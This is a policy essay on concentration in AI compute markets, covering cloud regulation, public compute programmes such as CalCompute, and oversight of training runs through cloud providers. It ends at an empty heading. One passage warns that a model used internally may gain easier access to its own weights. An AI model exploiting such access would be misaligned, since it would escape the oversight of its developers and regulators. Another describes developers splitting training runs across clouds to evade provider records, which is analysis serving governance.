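Designation would let the Commission enforce stricter rules, such as unbundling services and mandatory interoperability, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. But designation would not create the full equal-access duty that Narechania and Sitaraman want, because the Act's explicit duty to give business users fair and non-discriminatory terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not the cloud. Amazon could become a gatekeeper and still have no clear obligation to rent scarce chips to outsiders on the terms its own model builders get. The Commission opened a separate inquiry in November 2025 into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing, and it could propose changes.

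Britain has done more to investigate the cloud market than to regulate it. The Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Cloud services market investigation*, which closed on July 31, 2025, recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. That status would let the CMA impose binding rules on their conduct.

In March 2026 the CMA's board put that off and accepted promises from the two companies, each of which has up to 40% of British cloud spending. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both would drop exit fees for customers who switch, over a period of at least 180 days, and charge less for moving data between clouds in regular use. They would also connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments,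 launches Microsoft investigation* describes the commitments as non-binding.

The CMA has been tougher on software licences. It found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. A company that runs this software on Amazon's cloud therefore pays more, which makes Azure look cheaper. An equal-access duty forbids this kind of discrimination, which is better documented than any of the concerns about AI chips. The CMA saw no material progress on the issue in March, and in May it opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software.

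The CMA proposed on October 16 to designate Microsoft for that software. Possible remedies include action on how Microsoft bundles its products and easier integration for other developers, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*. The consultation has closed, and the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. The CMA also concluded in October that Amazon and Microsoft could do more on cloud services. Its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records a call for evidence on November 19 about developers' use of two tools that can make switching clouds awkward. One manages who has access to what, and the other, Kubernetes, runs software across many machines.

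The United States has no comparable law on cloud switching. The Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on cloud competition in 2023. In January 2025 its staff warned in a study that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers. Neither step created binding rules. News outlets reported in late 2024 that the commission was investigating Microsoft, including its cloud and licensing practices. The commission rarely comments on open investigations, so the status of that one in late 2026 is uncertain.

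Abolishing exit fees will help a bank or a retailer more than a frontier developer. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, moving ten petabytes of training data would cost $500,000, which is trivial for a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute. Its main difficulties are finding another provider with enough chips and adapting its software if those chips are of a different kind. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of adapting software, at least to a degree, but they can't relieve a shortage of chips.

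### Can anyone police this?

Critics of conduct duties say that a supplier can favour its own business in many ways and that a regulator will catch few of them. The British case gives them some support. The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group, complained in 2026 that three and a half years had been lost since the communications regulator, Ofcom, began studying the cloud market. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* quotes Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warning that voluntary commitments are "difficult to enforce". But Kip Meek, who had chaired the CMA's investigation, called the decision sensible and pragmatic, and saw the voluntary approach as a way to limit a remedy's unintended consequences.

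A legal duty with penalties would answer part of Hansford's complaint about promises. The licensing case also suggests that detection is not always the hard part. The CMA used its power to demand information and found the price difference, but more than a year later it had still not imposed a remedy.

Hidden favouritism in service is harder to catch, but a regulator could make suppliers log every order, including those from their own businesses, with the type of chip, the price and the delivery date. If chips for Gemini arrived after 30 days on average and chips for other customers after 120, Google would have to explain why. The regulator wouldn't need a customer willing to complain, or proof that the delay was deliberate.

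A log of chip deliveries and prices wouldn't show every advantage a company gives its own models. Google could design its next TPU around Gemini's needs, and Gemini would benefit most even if every customer got the chip on the same day at the same price. A regulator would struggle to tell whether this was favouritism or simply good engineering. Structural separation would prevent it only if chips and models had to be in separate companies.

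Congress cannot avoid the work of policing by choosing separation either, if Narechania and Sitaraman are right that a separated supplier also needs equal-access duties. Separation would make the job smaller, since the regulator would no longer have to examine a company's dealings with itself. But the regulator would still need the log to check how the supplier treated outsiders. The log would also show a safety regulator which developers were gathering enough chips to train a frontier model.

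## The case for public compute

Unlike separation and equal-access duties, a public option would put some AI chips under public ownership, so that researchers, agencies and perhaps small companies could get compute without going to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue for one in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They want the US government to own and run its own cloud, data and models, and to regulate the private industry much as it regulates utilities.

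Proponents of public compute expect a public option to discipline private suppliers. A company bidding for a government contract has to offer a better price and take the deadline more seriously if it knows the government could do the work itself. Proponents also worry that a supplier's leaders might refuse to serve the government because they dislike a policy, citing Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine.

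Advocates also argue that public compute could support work that companies neglect. A company has little reason to pay for research whose benefits it can't charge for, however large they are. Sitaraman and Pascal note that technology companies have spent billions of dollars deciding which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, mention energy systems, education and democratic deliberation as other uses that advocates have in mind.

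The last argument is state capacity, meaning the government's own ability to do things and to judge the work of others. An agency that runs AI systems has staff who can tell whether a contractor's price is fair. A regulator setting the rent for a chip, for instance, has to guess how long the chip will last. An agency with its own data centre, even a modest one, would know how often chips fail and how useful the old ones still are.

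During a shortage, the government would also have to secure the chips. Joel Dodge, who like Sitaraman works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has suggested using the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders ahead of others. It also lets the government make loans, commit to purchases in advance and install equipment in public or private plants. The government could therefore require Nvidia to supply a public data centre before supplying Microsoft. But the order wouldn't increase the number of chips in the short run, so some other customer would have to wait.

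### Four approaches

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to own and operate the machines. Most governments with a public AI programme have been less ambitious. Sitaraman and Parek count any government effort to develop a layer of the AI stack as public AI, but leave out regulation and open-source projects with no government backing. They sort the programmes into four approaches, and a country may use more than one.

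| Approach | How the government provides AI | Example | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Contracts, subsidies or donations from private firms | US research pilot, IndiaAI | Speed |
| Networked collaboration | Funding for universities and non-profits that run the machines | Empire AI in New York | Builds on existing research institutions |
| State-corporate fusion | State-owned firms, investment funds and influence over private ones | China | Direct influence over the whole stack |
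| Public option | Services the government creates and runs itself | CalCompute, if California builds it | Independence from private suppliers |

(The last example is an inference from California's statute.)

When the government outsources provision to Amazon, Amazon gains a customer instead of a competitor. Sitaraman and Parek warn that such contracts can entrench the dominant firms and leave the government dependent on them, with too little knowledge to negotiate well. Networked collaboration avoids some of these problems, but a university network needs years of substantial funding before it can compete with private companies for staff and equipment. So the argument that public compute disciplines suppliers applies mainly to a public option in the strict sense, while the argument that it supports neglected research could justify any approach that gives researchers compute.

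### CalCompute

California has twice tried to write a public option into law. State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, combined a public cloud called CalCompute with safety rules for frontier developers, including annual audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. The veto also blocked CalCompute, although the bill's most disputed provisions had little to do with it.

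Wiener tried again with a narrower bill, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, called CalCompute a "world-leading public option" in *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025). The group expected the new cloud to disrupt the concentration of AI infrastructure among Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

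The law creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members to write a plan for that cloud, but doesn't order anyone to build it. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight members, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027, and it dissolves once the legislature has the report.

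The report has to survey California's existing public, private and non-profit cloud infrastructure, estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, and suggest who could pay. It also has to recommend how to govern and run the service, and how to decide which users and projects get compute. It has to address how to strengthen the state's technology workforce and how to give priority to people already in the public sector. The consortium also has to describe any proposed deals with outside companies and show that they meet the law's terms.

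The law requires CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to operate it, so the state couldn't comply by handing out vouchers for Amazon's cloud. The consortium must also make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. A university-run CalCompute would look a lot like networked collaboration, although the state would still own a cloud.

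All of this takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, and there is no sign that it has. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for an April hearing, included a request for money to carry out SB 53, but only for one manager at the Department of Technology to work on the safety provisions. The State of California's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026), a chapter of the enacted budget's summary, lists $1 million to expand the use of Poppy, a chatbot the state built for its employees, and nothing for CalCompute. In August, the state's register of agency reports, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed a due date for the consortium's report but no filing. If the legislature hasn't funded the consortium, nobody has a legal duty to deliver the report, and the deadline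 may pass without one.

A private non-profit that also calls itself CalCompute is writing its own report for the same deadline. It describes this as the report SB 53 requires, but the law assigns that report to the consortium, and the group acknowledges that it is not a government agency. It was trying to raise about $13,700, with $10,000 to rent compute and the rest for language models to help write the report. As of May 2026, according to CalCompute's website, the legislature had still appropriated nothing for the public cloud.

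Universities may be the first to build public compute. In November 2026, the University of California was considering its own data centres and alternatives to ChatGPT but had made no formal proposal, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). California's community colleges had asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, at what they called a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions".

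The University of California has announced another deal with OpenAI. Its previous contract set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that rate, $21 million would buy ChatGPT for 175,000 people for a year. The colleges could plausibly do better by running open-weight models on a few hundred chips, since a student who wants help with an essay rarely needs the best model available.

### Programmes that exist

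Other governments have built or rented much more computing capacity than California has. Most of the figures below are from 2025, and some of the programmes have probably grown since.

| Programme | Size | Money | Users | How they get time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | About 5,000 H100s | No single budget; agencies and companies contribute | US researchers and educators | Free, after review of a proposal |
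| Empire AI (New York) | A few hundred chips in its first machines | $400m at launch, partly private; later over $500m | Researchers at member institutions | Members share out the time |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol, about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | £300m at first; £1bn more promised in 2025 | Researchers and small companies | Free; short applications for small projects, competitions for large ones |
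| AI factories (EU) | 19 sites chosen, linked to public supercomputers | Part of a supercomputing budget of about €7bn for 2021–27 | Researchers, start-ups, small companies | Free; quick checks up to 50,000 chip-hours, fuller review above that |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Up to five planned, each with about 100,000 chips | Planned €20bn fund, plus private investment | Industry, researchers, public bodies | Not settled in the original plan |
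| IndiaAI | About 38,000 chips in private data centres | ₹10,372 crore ($1.2bn) over five years for the whole programme | Start-ups, researchers, students, agencies | Subsidised rent, often under $1 an hour |

The non-profit CalCompute estimated the size of the American pilot and calls it insufficient for national research needs. A federal task force recommended a full version in 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot that followed was meant to widen access to AI, but it relies heavily on gifts from firms that already dominate the field. Amazon and other companies provide compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given access to their models.

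New York spent its money on computers. Sitaraman and Parek describe the state as a financial backer that leaves technical decisions to scientists at the partner universities. The state did decide to put the computers at the university in Buffalo, a city that has plenty of hydropower and would benefit from the jobs.

India's programme has more chips than any other already operating, but the government doesn't own them. Private companies bid to supply chips at an hourly price, and the government asked other bidders to match the lowest offers. It then paid up to 40% of the bill for approved users. A large buyer can push prices down this way without a public option, by making suppliers compete. This might not work as well when the contracts end, if chips are scarce and the suppliers have other customers.

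The allocation rules indicate what each programme is for. A European start-up that gets 50,000 chip-hours can use about 70 chips for a month. Meta used about 31 million hours on H100 chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, more than 600 times as much. India has allowed much larger projects. In 2025 it gave one start-up, Sarvam, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, to train a model for Indian languages.

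These rules also screen customers, more strictly than many commercial customers are screened. Reviewers mostly check scientific merit and eligibility, but they could add a safety check to the application form. They would need to look closely only at the few projects that get enough compute to train a capable model, and could clear the thousands of small ones quickly. CalCompute's consortium could recommend something similar, because its report has to cover how to choose users and projects.

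### What $400 million buys

Empire AI's original budget can be used to estimate how much compute public money buys. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses about two kilowatts, counting cooling and networking, so a gigawatt can run about 500,000 of them. At Huang's lower figure, each chip costs about $100,000, including its share of the data centre.

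This is twice the round number in the earlier rent example, but it is for a newer chip that does about 2.5 times as much work as an H100. As a rough check, Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which uses older chips, cost £225 million (about $300 million), or $55,000 for each of its 5,448 chips.

A university might pay less than $100,000 if it already had a suitable building and power supply. It would also have to pay to run the chips, and the third row of the table uses an assumed running cost of 10% of the purchase price each year. For comparison, xAI planned to install about 550,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis, one of the largest private clusters of 2026 and possibly the largest.

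| What the $400m has to cover | Cost per chip | Chips | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking only | $60,000 | 6,700 | 1.2% |
| The complete data centre | $100,000 | 4,000 | 0.7% |
| The data centre and five years of running it | $150,000 | 2,700 | 0.5% |

The middle row equals about 10,000 H100s. Josh You's estimate of TPU shipments implies that Broadcom was shipping that much computing power every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

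A public cluster this small can't do much to lower cloud prices. It would have added 0.06% to the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. If a 1% increase in supply lowers rents by 1%, a $4 hourly rent would fall by a quarter of a cent. The drop would be even smaller while chip production is the bottleneck, because the public cluster would mostly use chips that a private cloud would otherwise have bought. Customers with access to the public cluster would save money, but everyone still waiting for access would pay the private price.

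Buying 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have cost a government about $6.4 billion at these prices. With global capacity growing 3.3 times a year, the same machines would have made up only 0.3% a year later. To affect prices, a public option would therefore need to keep buying compute at the industry's pace, rather than rely on a single grant to build a supercomputer.

Europe's gigafactories come closest to the necessary scale. Five sites with 100,000 Blackwell chips each would cost about $50 billion, more than twice the planned public fund. Private partners would have to cover much of the rest, and would presumably want a say in who uses the chips and at what price.

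The numbers look much better for research. If each of the 4,000 chips ran for 7,000 hours a year, the cluster would provide 28 million chip-hours, enough for 5,600 projects of 5,000 chip-hours each. It could instead train about two models a year, each with as much computation as Meta's largest Llama of 2024, but that would leave no capacity for anyone else, and the models would be far behind the frontier of late 2026. A cluster of this size seems well worth having for a state's universities, though it shouldn't be expected to lower Amazon's prices.

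### Lockwood's objections

Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI infrastructure business, bluntly criticises Sitaraman and Pascal's paper in a 2024 blog post, *A critique of the call for public AI*. His biggest complaint is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that a public programme could attract "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood replies that no such people exist in AI. He argues that the government would have to pay some AI staff more than the president to match industry pay, and that many would still dislike the slow pace and the bureaucracy.

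This objection is strongest against government-built frontier models, which need the people OpenAI and Anthropic most want to hire. It matters less for a shared cluster. New York, Britain and the EU mostly rely on universities and existing supercomputing centres, which aren't bound by federal pay scales and already employ people who can run large machines. CalCompute's likely home in the University of California would give it the same advantage. The universities will still lose some good engineers to industry, as they do now.

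Lockwood also accuses the paper of treating private companies as something to escape. He points out that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have worked with industry for decades to build supercomputers, and that a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Much of the software for training AI is also open source, so the government can already use it and contribute to it.

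The existing programmes partly support Lockwood's argument. All of them buy or rent chips from private designers, and none is trying to build a complete public stack from silicon upwards. But some depend more than others on companies' continued cooperation. Bristol would still have its supercomputer if Nvidia stopped working with it, whereas the American pilot would lose part of its compute if donors withdrew, and India would have to find new suppliers. Lockwood's own examples are mostly of contractors operating publicly owned machines, so they support partnership but don't show that the government can do without ownership.

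Public compute also depends on politicians continuing to fund it. Lockwood remembers Congress failing to pass a budget while he was working on a government system. He kept getting paid only because he worked for a contractor. He notes that a private company would lose a lot of money if a data centre full of chips sat idle for weeks.

Idle chips raise the cost of each hour of use, because most of a chip's cost is fixed. In the example with five years of running costs, a chip costs $150,000 and works for 35,000 hours, which comes to $4.29 an hour. A private cloud with the same costs and a 30% margin would charge $6.12. The public cluster would be cheaper only if it kept its chips busy more than 70% as much as the private company did. The federal shutdown of late 2025 lasted 43 days, or about 12% of a year, so even a complete stop of that length wouldn't have eliminated the saving. Poor scheduling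 throughout the year would threaten the saving more than a shutdown like that.

Political delay has done more damage before the machines are built than after. In August 2024, Britain's new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced without funding, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. It promised new money the following year. California enacted a law for CalCompute in September 2025 but has apparently appropriated no money for it. A year's delay would put a private developer behind its competitors. It is less serious for university research, although a cluster planned around 2025 chips may be out of date when it opens.

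Lockwood doubts that public machines are reliable enough for serious AI training. He would like to see one of the government laboratories' top-ten supercomputers finish training a trillion-parameter model, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper. The closest example is Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that public researchers in Switzerland finished training in 2025 on Alps, a public supercomputer then in the world's top ten. Apertus is less than a tenth of the size he had in mind.

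His objection to the cost is strong. He calls it intractable for the government to compete head-on with the largest AI companies, and the budget buys less than 1% of Colossus 2. Proposals for public safety testing have the same problem if they require the government to have its own frontier model, but testers with access to a company's model need far less compute.

On the neglected research, he argues that a tool that helps veterans claim benefits is an application, while most of the money in a public AI stack would go into the infrastructure underneath it. The government could pay for the tool and rent the compute, which seems right for many of the uses that advocates propose. Owning the machines makes more sense for research that keeps many chips in use all year, or for hospital and student records that an institution doesn't want to send to an outside company.

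In discussing dependence, Lockwood asks when a major technology firm has ever withheld an important service from the government over politics. That was a fair question in 2024, but in early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A supplier can therefore refuse the government, though many people would call that refusal a safeguard and would worry about a government that didn't need a supplier's consent.

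He also finds it odd to accuse such a fiercely competitive industry of lacking competition. Model developers do compete hard, but Nvidia's 75% margin suggests that chip designers face less competition. A public cloud full of Nvidia chips may take some business from Amazon, but it gives Nvidia another customer, not another competitor. Governments that want to put pressure on Nvidia could buy from its rivals, as Cambridge did when it chose Intel, though their researchers would have to use less familiar software.

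## The case for putting oversight of compute first

Proposals for separation, utility rules and public compute are all based on the view that AI has too few suppliers, or that its suppliers have too much power. Compute governance researchers are more interested in what a government can do while there are few suppliers. They would set up oversight first, then judge each market reform partly by whether that oversight would still work.

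### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people that a developer also needs. Algorithms can be hard to control. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Four properties make compute easier to govern.

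Compute has four properties that help officials oversee it. First, a large cluster is hard to hide. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it needs a big building, permits and a power connection. Some data centres are underground, though, and a satellite can't tell what the chips are calculating. Second, a supplier can withhold compute by disconnecting a customer, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm that someone has already downloaded. Third, officials can count compute, since the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run set an upper limit on the size of a training run. Fourth, compute has few suppliers, which Sastry and colleagues think strengthens the other three properties.

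Concentration helps governments withhold compute much more than it helps them detect data centres. A 100-megawatt data centre is just as visible if a little-known company owns it, although inspectors would have more owners to question about what was running inside if the industry were less concentrated. Withholding compute is harder when there are many suppliers, because a customer needs only one willing supplier. Suppose a government tells every supplier to refuse a customer, and each has an independent 95% chance of complying. The chance that they all refuse is 86% with three suppliers and 36% with 20.

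A regulator could count advanced AI chips as they leave the factory because TSMC makes most of them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says this would be considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold and moved. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, and wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier development.

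The proposals focus on training because it takes far more chips than running a model does. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a copy takes only a few. Once a model's weights leak, a regulator would have to watch thousands of small clusters.

This advantage may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that controls that take a long time to develop, such as meters built into the chips, need to be ready before advanced chipmaking spreads. Even if it never spreads, better algorithms threaten the advantage. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips to train today, two years of progress would cut that to about 5,600 at the slow rate and 14 at the fast one. A regulator could plausibly find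 a cluster of 5,600 chips but would have little hope of finding one of 14.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will still need enormous clusters, so compute governance can keep covering the frontier. That helps if the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead, but much less if it comes from a fixed capability, such as designing a pathogen, that gets cheaper to reach every year.

### Four jobs for cloud providers

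Most developers have rented at least some of their compute, which puts cloud companies in a good position to watch large training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud companies to banks, which check customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, and proposes four roles for these companies.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
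|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect model weights and other secrets from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against well-funded experts |
| Recording | Keep records of who uses how much compute | Providers already do much of this for billing |
| Verifying | Check identities, recognise large training runs and estimate their size | Likely for large jobs; checking the training data would require access to it |
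| Enforcing | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not yet for one model |

Heim and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, if the chips average 34% of their top speed. (Nvidia's published speed for the chip gives a figure closer to 40,000.) Few customers rent nearly that many. If a developer planned such a run, the provider would confirm the developer's identity, and could usually recognise training from how heavily the chips were used and how much data passed between them. It would then ask for proof that the developer had notified the government, and withhold the chips until it got an answer.

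The developer could try to avoid this by training for 18 days on each of five clouds in turn, so that each provider recorded only a fifth of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at how much compute a customer uses at once, as well as the total. They also want providers to share information with each other, which is simpler among five providers than among 50.

Even so, covering the biggest firms isn't enough. At the end of 2025, 29% of the world's AI compute was outside the five largest hyperscalers' ownership. That was about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 70 of these training runs at once if someone could bring the chips together. Barnett similarly argues that the absolute number of smuggled and hidden chips outside the system matters, however small their share.

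### When the cloud company has a stake in the model

Cloud companies make money by accepting customers, so Sastry and colleagues want the government to set the conditions for who may train a model, and cloud companies to apply them. The conflict of interest is worse when the provider also owns the developer or has a large stake in it. Google's cloud business, for example, would be checking on the Gemini team, and both would lose money if a safety rule delayed the model.

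Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. They would add outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, and later perhaps rules like those that keep banks sound, under which a provider could lose its licence or its access to new chips. They also want providers to be independent enough from developers, and suggest limiting the closest partnerships, including through antitrust law.

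Here Heim and colleagues agree with the advocates of structural separation, though for a different reason. They worry that an integrated company will be too lenient with its own developer, while Khan worries that it will treat outside developers too harshly.

Separation also does little to reduce the concentration that oversight needs, since it leaves the number of clouds unchanged. It could even give the regulator another source of information, because developers that build their own data centres, as OpenAI and Anthropic are starting to do, otherwise have no outside provider to keep records on them. Replacing three large clouds with 30 small ones would be much harder to reconcile with this kind of oversight.

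An independent provider still has reason to overlook problems with a big customer, since it doesn't want to lose the business. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors make spot checks and that policymakers create a register of advanced chip sales. If the register showed that a provider had bought 500,000 chips and its records accounted for only 300,000, inspectors could ask where the rest were.

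### The natural-monopoly argument

Another argument for putting regulation first is that the market may produce only one or two leading developers whatever competition authorities do. Vipra and Korinek (2023) make this argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, citing, as Narechania did, the high fixed cost of training. A developer can also use the same model to write code, plan holidays and answer customers' questions. Scarce chips, data and engineers make it even harder for a newcomer to catch up.

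The table gives invented figures for the total annual cost per user if one developer serves everyone and if five share the market equally. In this example, each developer has to train its own model, and serving a user costs $50 a year.

| Users and annual training cost per developer | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million users, $2bn | $70 | $150 |
| 1 billion users, $2bn | $52 | $60 |
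| 1 billion users, $20bn | $70 | $150 |

Serving a small market with five developers costs more than twice as much as serving it with one, but only 15% more if the market is ten times larger. If training then becomes ten times more expensive, the original gap returns. The tendency towards monopoly therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than the number of paying users. This tendency also weakens if serving each user becomes expensive, because a larger developer saves little on those costs.

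Vipra and Korinek expected strong concentration only at the frontier, with plenty of competition among weaker models. They argue that customers who can't easily switch have little power to demand a better product, so regulators should set standards for safety, privacy, reliability and interoperability, much as they do for utilities. They suggest that regulators could audit models, license developers, or require them to spend a certain proportion on safety research, as banks have to hold capital against their risks.

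Regulators should also stop the leading developer from using its position to take over application markets. Vipra and Korinek point out that OpenAI gave a few companies early access to GPT-4, including the payments firm Stripe, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. They want close scrutiny of such deals, of mergers and of exclusive cloud contracts. Breaking companies up is a last resort. One form of breakup would bar investors in frontier developers from also investing in compute, which is close to what advocates of separation want from the start.

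### What has held since 2023

The prediction about frontier models has not held so far. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their paper completed within a year, Korinek and Vipra (2024) count 14 companies whose models beat the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 18 months. The two economists now describe "fierce competition" among models and treat concentration as a later possibility.

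The market for language-model services has also become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for these services, finds that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. It calls the market "moderately concentrated", but the 2023 guidelines of the American antitrust agencies classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The market is still an oligopoly, though OpenAI no longer dominates it.

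Counting the developers of frontier models, regardless of their sales, gives a much lower concentration score of about 490, equivalent to about 20 equal firms, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain. But Chinese and American organisations released nearly 90% of the 164 frontier models in the paper's sample for 2025. Rules for every frontier developer would therefore have to cover many companies, but the Chinese and American governments could write most of those rules.

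The chip market has changed less than the model market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024, and it still had about 90% of the wider market for AI accelerators in 2026. This difference counts against the natural-monopoly argument, which is about models, but supports compute governance, which depends on concentration in the layers below models, such as chips.

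The market for models could still move towards monopoly. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a popular model gathers more data from its users, gets better and attracts more of them. In its mathematical model, the industry moves towards monopoly once this effect is strong enough compared with how fast old data loses value. The paper doesn't establish that real companies have reached that point. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts instead that open-weight models will turn models into a commodity. Chinese open-weight models did account for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, but its customers are unusually likely to shop around, so the figure probably exaggerates how far the whole market has moved.

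The case for safety standards doesn't depend on there being a monopoly. A customer can switch from an unreliable chatbot, but switching won't protect anyone from a stranger who uses a dangerous model to attack a power grid. Competition gives developers little reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

### Duties and proposals in 2026

Some laws already use compute to decide which developers to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model and protect it from theft. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. But these duties fall on developers, who count the operations themselves, and neither law requires the cloud provider to check their count.

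President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 would have gone further. It required companies to report very large clusters and told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the cloud rule. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend that rule to American developers.

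Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a different approach on July 21, 2026. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) describes a package of bills that includes mandatory testing of frontier models before release, led by the National Security Agency (NSA). The testing bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require a developer to give the NSA the model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. But the developer wouldn't have to wait for the tests to finish, obtain approval or fix anything the NSA found, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

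A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the NSA's guidance. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, less than 0.4% of a $10 billion annual compute budget. The bill is still stricter than Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which lets developers choose whether to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release.

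Warner's bill covers models by what they can do, or could do after modification, instead of by how much compute went into training. It therefore doesn't rely on a fixed threshold that better algorithms would make obsolete. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and a developer has little reason to look hard for a dangerous capability. Requiring tests above a low compute threshold, then using Warner's standard to decide what happens next, would probably work better than either approach alone. The bill's duty is also tied to commercial release, so it may miss a model that a developer uses only internally. Sastry and colleagues warn that such use can be riskier, because the model may have easier access to private code and its own weights.

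Another bill in the package would incidentally help with detection. The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would require every data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report its electricity and water use, and the federal government would publish the figures each year. At two kilowatts per Blackwell chip, 25 megawatts could power about 12,500 chips, or roughly 31,000 H100-equivalents. By Heim and colleagues' estimate, a site that size would take about six months to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The public would therefore have a fairly complete list of places where someone could train a frontier model, but the reports wouldn't show who was using the chips.

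The package also includes the AI AGENT Act, which would require large online platforms to admit AI agents, programs that act for a user, for example by shopping or booking travel. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a register of trusted agents and could act quickly against those that abused their users' trust. Warner's proposal combines a right of access with screening, but for online platforms rather than compute.

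King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends, but expected the issues to return in 2027. The firm also reported that leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them.

### Who controls the regulator?

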